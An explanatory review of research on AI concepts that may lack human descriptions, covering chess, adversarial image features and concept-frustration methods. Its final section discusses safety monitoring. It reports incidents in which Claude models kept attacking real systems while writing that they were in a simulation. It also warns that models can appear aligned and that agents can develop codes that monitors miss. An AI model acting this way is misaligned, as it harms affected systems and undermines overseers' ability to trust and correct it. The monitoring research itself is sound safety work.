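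Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine's own concept by training a word to elicit answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. English has no word for what such answers share. The trained word produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. People can therefore often use the word to get these answers without knowing what it means or being able to recognise such an answer.

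### What learning adds to a name

A name lets someone who has seen no examples predict new cases, but Schut and colleagues avoided names because the available ones were too coarse. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and nobody could find AlphaZero's move from that phrase. Studying a few worked examples seems to have given the grandmasters something more precise. People can therefore learn concepts for which every short description is too vague.

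Go players may also have learned concepts from machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues showing that human play improved after programs surpassed people. Graham, in *Article*, a post on a computer chess forum, quotes an MIT Technology Review report in which a player describes learning from AI as "developing a gut feeling". In the same report, Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. But players can also improve by memorising moves. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, conclude that AI has advanced knowledge of the game while reducing diversity. Reduced diversity would be expected if some of the learning were copying. The chess study tested players on new positions, which helps rule out memorisation.

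Learning a concept from examples has drawbacks that naming it avoids. Schut and colleagues could choose their examples only because they had already located the concept as a vector. A player who has learned the concept can't teach it without examples. The player's rule may also differ from AlphaZero's but match it on the puzzles, as with Quine's rabbit, and without a description it is harder to see where the two rules would give different results.

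Whether a concept is learnable also depends on the learner. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only players at the limit of human knowledge could learn these ideas, so their results are weak evidence of what a club player could learn.

Finally, a learned concept is easiest to trust when the learner can check it against something external. In chess, a player can try the move and see what happens. Hewitt and colleagues tested their definitions only on language models, so it is unknown whether people who read a definition or studied the examples could pick out new answers that fit the concept. Without such a test, people who feel they have grasped a machine's concept cannot tell whether their intuition is correct.

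## Are there representations that no human description fits?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles seem to have learned ideas that nobody could put into a few words. Pierucci and colleagues consider a stronger possibility, that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept at all. They write M for everything a particular model represents and uses, H for the part that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, and X for the rest:

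M = H ∪ X, with nothing in both H and X

They call the members of X xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". A model could outperform people at everything, or have goals its makers never intended, and still have no xeno-representations, as long as people could understand its representations once someone explained them. Davidson's argument that we could never recognise an untranslatable language doesn't rule out xeno-representations, because researchers can measure what a representation does without translating it.

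### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues first approach the question by counting. They treat each possible activation vector at one place in a network as a state, and any set of states as a property. For example, "states in which activation along the refusal direction is above a certain threshold" picks out one set. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. One could number all possible descriptions in a single list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order.

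If a network has infinitely many states, no numbered list can include every property of those states. Given any such list, we can assign a different state to each number and define a new property that includes the first state exactly when property 1 leaves it out, the second exactly when property 2 leaves it out, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list for at least one state, so the list is incomplete. This is Cantor's theorem applied to the states of a network. Because finite descriptions can be numbered, it means that some properties have no finite description.

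Real computers store activations with limited precision, so the number of states is finite and every property of them can be described, but the description may be very long. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A property is either true or false of each state, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties. A list of 1,024 yeses and noes describes any one of them. Few have a much shorter description, because there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of under 1,000 binary digits, enough for fewer than one property in 16 million. With 300 such units, the list for a single property would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

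### What the count leaves open

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary and that no model uses them. Such properties don't count as representations. Even with ten units, a unit in the next layer can pick out only a tiny fraction of the properties, because it reads the ten through ten weights and a bias. If the computer stores each of these 11 numbers as 16 binary digits, the whole rule takes 176 digits, so such units can pick out at most 2¹⁷⁶ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ properties.

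Adding layers lets a network compute more properties, but its program and weights are always a finite string of symbols that describes exactly what it computes. A network on a real computer therefore can't compute a property that has no finite description, so the counting argument can't show that any network has a representation without one.

It is harder to tell whether a representation has a description that a person can grasp. A list of weights describes a network exactly, but nobody understood the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock until Nanda and colleagues found its rule about angles on a circle. Even a short, exact definition may not be enough for a person to grasp a representation, as with Hewitt and colleagues' word for answers that a stronger model would rate as more probable.

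Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. The theorems don't require that people be able to understand the function. So nothing in the design of a network keeps X empty, and what the network represents depends on training. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap with human concepts in language models, which learn mostly from human writing, but see no reason to think the overlap is complete.

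### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

If X were large, one might expect interpretability researchers to have come across it. Instead, they report directions for refusal, sentiment, truth and other things that already have names. Pierucci and colleagues call this a Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen aliens in a vast universe.

They answer that the methods rely on human labels and so mostly find concepts that people already have (H). Probes, steering vectors and Network Dissection all need a person to supply the concepts. A sparse autoencoder doesn't, but its users usually judge it by how easily they can label its entries. The J-space contains only concepts that match a word in the model's vocabulary.

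This answer is convincing for probes and steering vectors, but less so for the 2026 audits of neurons. Cammarata started from the network's own units and found few that he couldn't describe, and the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested held up fairly well. If foreign concepts were common in single neurons, these results should have been worse. Nobody has audited combinations of neurons in this way, so these results don't cover them.

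### What a candidate would have to show

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures in the model first and asking what they mean later. Researchers would have to find the same structure repeatedly across a defined set of inputs, and changing it would have to change the model's computation or behavior. Attempts to describe it would also have to produce weak or unstable labels, even though the structure itself is stable.

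They write the condition about changing the structure as

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Z is the candidate's value and Y is any outcome researchers can measure. The "do" means the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for an input that happens to produce it. The effect should be larger than the effect of an equally large change in a random direction, and researchers should confirm it on data they didn't use to find the candidate. Some sparse-autoencoder entries would fail this test. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study by Menon and colleagues in which entries matched recognisable features of the input but had little effect on the computation.

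No known representation has met all three conditions. Pierucci and colleagues catalogue possible xeno-representations, with provisional names such as "latent attractor", and describe them all as hypothetical. Some would be easy to describe. The "echoid", for example, would make words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter, which is odd but can be explained in one sentence.

They also suggest that a model might give meaning to points between concepts that people never place on one scale, such as love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Any two activation vectors have a midpoint, but the model may not use it, as Gupta and colleagues found for the points between Monday and Tuesday in Llama.

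The condition about labels is the weakest, because it depends on how hard people have tried. Unit 4e:55 looked like an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars from 2020 until Cammarata saw the V shape in 2026. AlphaZero's chess concepts come close to meeting all three conditions. Schut and colleagues located them as vectors and could describe them only vaguely, but the grandmasters seem to have learned some of them. A stricter test would therefore require that people fail to learn the model's way of sorting cases even after long practice with feedback.

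### Image patterns that look like noise

The best-studied candidates come from image recognition. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these errors arise because networks use patterns that help to predict the right class but that people can't see. Many researchers had thought of the errors as flaws in the networks.

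They define a feature f as any number computed from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change δ:

useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose f averages 0.2 on dogs (y = +1) and −0.2 on cats (y = −1). Then y · f(x) averages 0.2, so the feature is useful. If an invisible change can shift f by 0.5 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.3, so the feature isn't robust.

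To test whether a network can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every picture looked mislabelled. They chose a different target class for each picture, altered the picture invisibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. In one version they chose the target at random, and in the other they shifted the classes by a fixed rule, so that every cat, for example, might be labelled "deer". They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

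| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The shifted version provides stronger evidence, because a network that had learned from the visible content would call normal cats "deer" and score close to zero. The network trained on it scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from patterns in the invisible changes. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

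Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and also found that networks could learn from sets of this kind, but their other results narrow the claim. They trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights, and measured how much each altered image changed the four networks' average answer. Many of the smallest alterations hardly changed it, so these had relied on a flaw in one particular network. Larger alterations mostly did change it, which suggests that they used patterns in the data that all the networks had learned.

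Crawford and colleagues also made images designed to fool one network and not the others. After random cropping, rotation and recolouring, the attacked network classified about 86% of them correctly. Ordinary adversarial images still produced the false class 95% of the time after the same changes. Only patterns shared across networks are plausible candidates for X, since a blind spot in one network doesn't correspond to anything in the world.

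### Foreign or only faint

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that even the shared patterns are real features. They trained networks on pictures containing only non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then measured how well a simple classifier could sort pictures using what each network had learned, and divided this by the result the same method achieved with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary training with labels was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust features. On a second set of pictures, the lowest ratios were 0.134 and 0.672. They conclude that the patterns are shortcuts tied to one method of training.

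This is good evidence that non-robust features are less general than "tail" or "ears". They still belong in X, because a xeno-representation only has to be something that a particular model uses, even if it is useful for just one purpose. Networks trained with labels did learn from these patterns.

A more serious objection is that the noise may have an ordinary explanation. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that an attack works by pushing many ordinary features a little. If features overlap, as in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, raising feature i by δᵢ also raises the target feature by δᵢ times their overlap εᵢ, and the effects add up:

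change in target = Σ δᵢ εᵢ

If 200 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and an attacker raises each by 0.05, the target rises by 0.5. The 200 features may have nothing else in common, so the combined change looks like noise. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made a network easier to fool, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image network, so they used a sparse autoencoder's accuracy as a substitute. The autoencoder was more accurate on versions of the network that were harder to fool.

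On this account, a person could in principle describe the noise as a list of ordinary features and amounts. The list would be too long to be useful, but it would contain no concepts foreign to people.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two explanations in the same toy setting. It uses 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 features that are 30 times weaker to represent non-robust ones. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. Because the features differ only in strength, the experiment shows that a feature can be fragile without being any stranger than the others, but it can't show what the patterns in photographs are.

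People may likewise fail to recognise some patterns in photographs only because the patterns are faint. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are small parts of patterns people recognise from others that are accidents of how someone collected the pictures, and argues that many non-robust features are more interpretable than they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features to sort things if they could recognise them. Researchers could test whether faintness is the obstacle by showing volunteers strengthened versions of the patterns, with feedback, much as people slow down recordings of bat calls they can't otherwise hear in order to describe them. If the volunteers learned to predict the network's answers, the obstacle would be human eyesight rather than a lack of suitable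 concepts.

### Smell, touch and other senses

Networks that learn from sensors people don't have are a more natural place to look for representations that no human description fits, because human writing has less influence on them. Pierucci and colleagues cite T3, which learned a shared code for 13 types of touch sensor and 11 tasks, and another network that recognises odours from the combined signals of an array of gas sensors. It may be useful for such a network to distinguish two patterns of pressure that feel the same to everyone, or two mixtures of gases that smell the same. Languages also differ widely in how easily their speakers can name smells.

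Pierucci and colleagues say that some of the systems they discuss may make distinctions with no human counterpart. They report no tests in which someone changed such a distinction and observed the effect, or tried and failed to describe it. Even if nobody can smell a distinction, someone could describe it physically, for example as a rise in one gas sensor that comes before a rise in another. Another of their examples, the Principal Odor Map, however, places molecules in a learned space that preserves how their smells relate to one another for humans. It also predicts the responses of distantly related animal species, which suggests that some of its structure is common to the sense of smell in many species, including ours.

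### A concept missing from the list

Researchers may be able to detect a concept missing from their list by its effect on the listed ones. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and knows the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But a traveller who dives deep into the ocean gets closer to both. The traveller has no concept of depth, so the two distances no longer seem consistent with each other.

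To turn this into a test, give each pair of concepts a plus if they rise together and a minus if one falls as the other rises. The two distances have a minus. Depth also has a minus with each distance, because both shrink as depth grows. Multiplying the two signs that involve depth gives a plus, so, judging by depth alone, the distances should rise and fall together. Their own sign is a minus, and the mismatch is what Parisini and colleagues call concept frustration:

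sign(r, l) ≠ sign(r, j) × sign(l, j)

Here r and l are listed concepts and j is the unlisted one. No single scale can account for all three relations. The pattern is still logically consistent, since three quantities can all be negatively related to one another.

To find frustration in a network's activations, Parisini and colleagues train three further models on them. The first is an unrestricted classifier, which can use anything in the activations to do a task. The second is a sparse autoencoder, whose entries serve as candidates for the unlisted concept. The third, a concept bottleneck model, has to estimate the listed concepts first and then do the task from those estimates alone. Each listed concept and each dictionary entry is a direction. The similarity of directions q and d depends on what the classifier does along each:

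similarity = average of p(1 − p) (g · q)(g · d), rescaled to lie between −1 and 1

In this formula, p is the probability the classifier gives to one of the two answers, and g is the direction in which its score rises fastest. The average is over inputs the classifier is unsure about. Two directions count as similar if moving along either tends to push the answer the same way. Frustration measured this way was higher in 50 simulations of a round Earth than in 50 of a flat one (p-value 0.005). A version based on ordinary angles between the directions did not distinguish the two (p-value 0.12).

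They also tried it on real data, with three concepts per task. To detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, they used positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both correlate with intensity. To tell gulls from terns in photographs, they used white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the first two concepts was lower when the bottleneck model also learned the third (p = 0.0488).

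That result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the ten measurements behind it came from overlapping portions of the same data. The researchers also left out the missing concepts on purpose, and people already had names for them. The experiments therefore suggest that the method can detect a gap in a list of concepts, but they don't show that anything without a human name has ever filled one. The method does return a particular dictionary entry as the cause of the conflict, so researchers would know where to look.

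### Monitoring with an incomplete list

Developers who monitor AI systems look for things they can define, such as deception, power seeking or flattery of the user. Parisini and colleagues give a formula for what such a list can cost. In an idealised model, where every quantity follows a bell curve and the concepts add up, the best possible accuracy for a yes-or-no question using only the listed concepts is

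accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(S / U)

S is the strength of the signal in the listed concepts, including any part of the missing concept that can be predicted from them. U is the part that can't be predicted from them, plus noise. Suppose U is 1 and the listed concepts have a signal of 1 on their own, which gives an accuracy of 75%. If the missing concept is correlated with them and this strengthens the signal by half, S is 1.5² = 2.25 and the accuracy is 81%. If the correlation weakens the signal by half, S is 0.5² = 0.25 and the accuracy falls to 65%.

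The same thing happened when they trained models on 600 artificial datasets. Frustration made the bottleneck models less accurate and worsened their estimates of the listed concepts, so a monitor's reading for a familiar concept may be less reliable when an unfamiliar one is involved. The unrestricted classifiers did about as well with frustration as with reinforcement. So if a monitor that can use all the activations does much better than one limited to named concepts, the list is probably incomplete. The missing concept may be an ordinary one, such as intensity in the sarcasm task.

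A category can also fit what a model writes without explaining what the model does. Pierucci and colleagues describe incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, in which Claude models working on supposedly simulated cybersecurity exercises had access to real systems by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Clearer signs that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic afterwards warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of a xeno-representation, but "the model believed it was in a simulation" does not adequately explain what happened.

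Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching internal states to everyday psychological categories is too fragile a method in general. Studying a system's behavior avoids the need to name its internal states, but it also has limits. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety measures based on behavior can fail against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

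Groups of AI agents trained to work together may be the hardest to monitor using human categories. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Ohmer and colleagues in which two networks learned a code for a shared task. The networks came to represent the attributes in the code more strongly, and their representations became more alike. If developers reward agents only for coordinating well, nothing in the training favours distinctions that people would also make. A monitor could then recognise every word in the agents' messages but miss what a message changes inside the agent that receives it.

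Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose that safety researchers learn to detect, track and alter representations they cannot yet interpret. If a direction has preceded harmful actions in tests, a monitor can raise an alarm whenever it is strongly active, and developers can try suppressing it. But someone has to observe the harm before connecting the direction to it. Without a description, nobody can work out from the direction alone which other situations would activate it.
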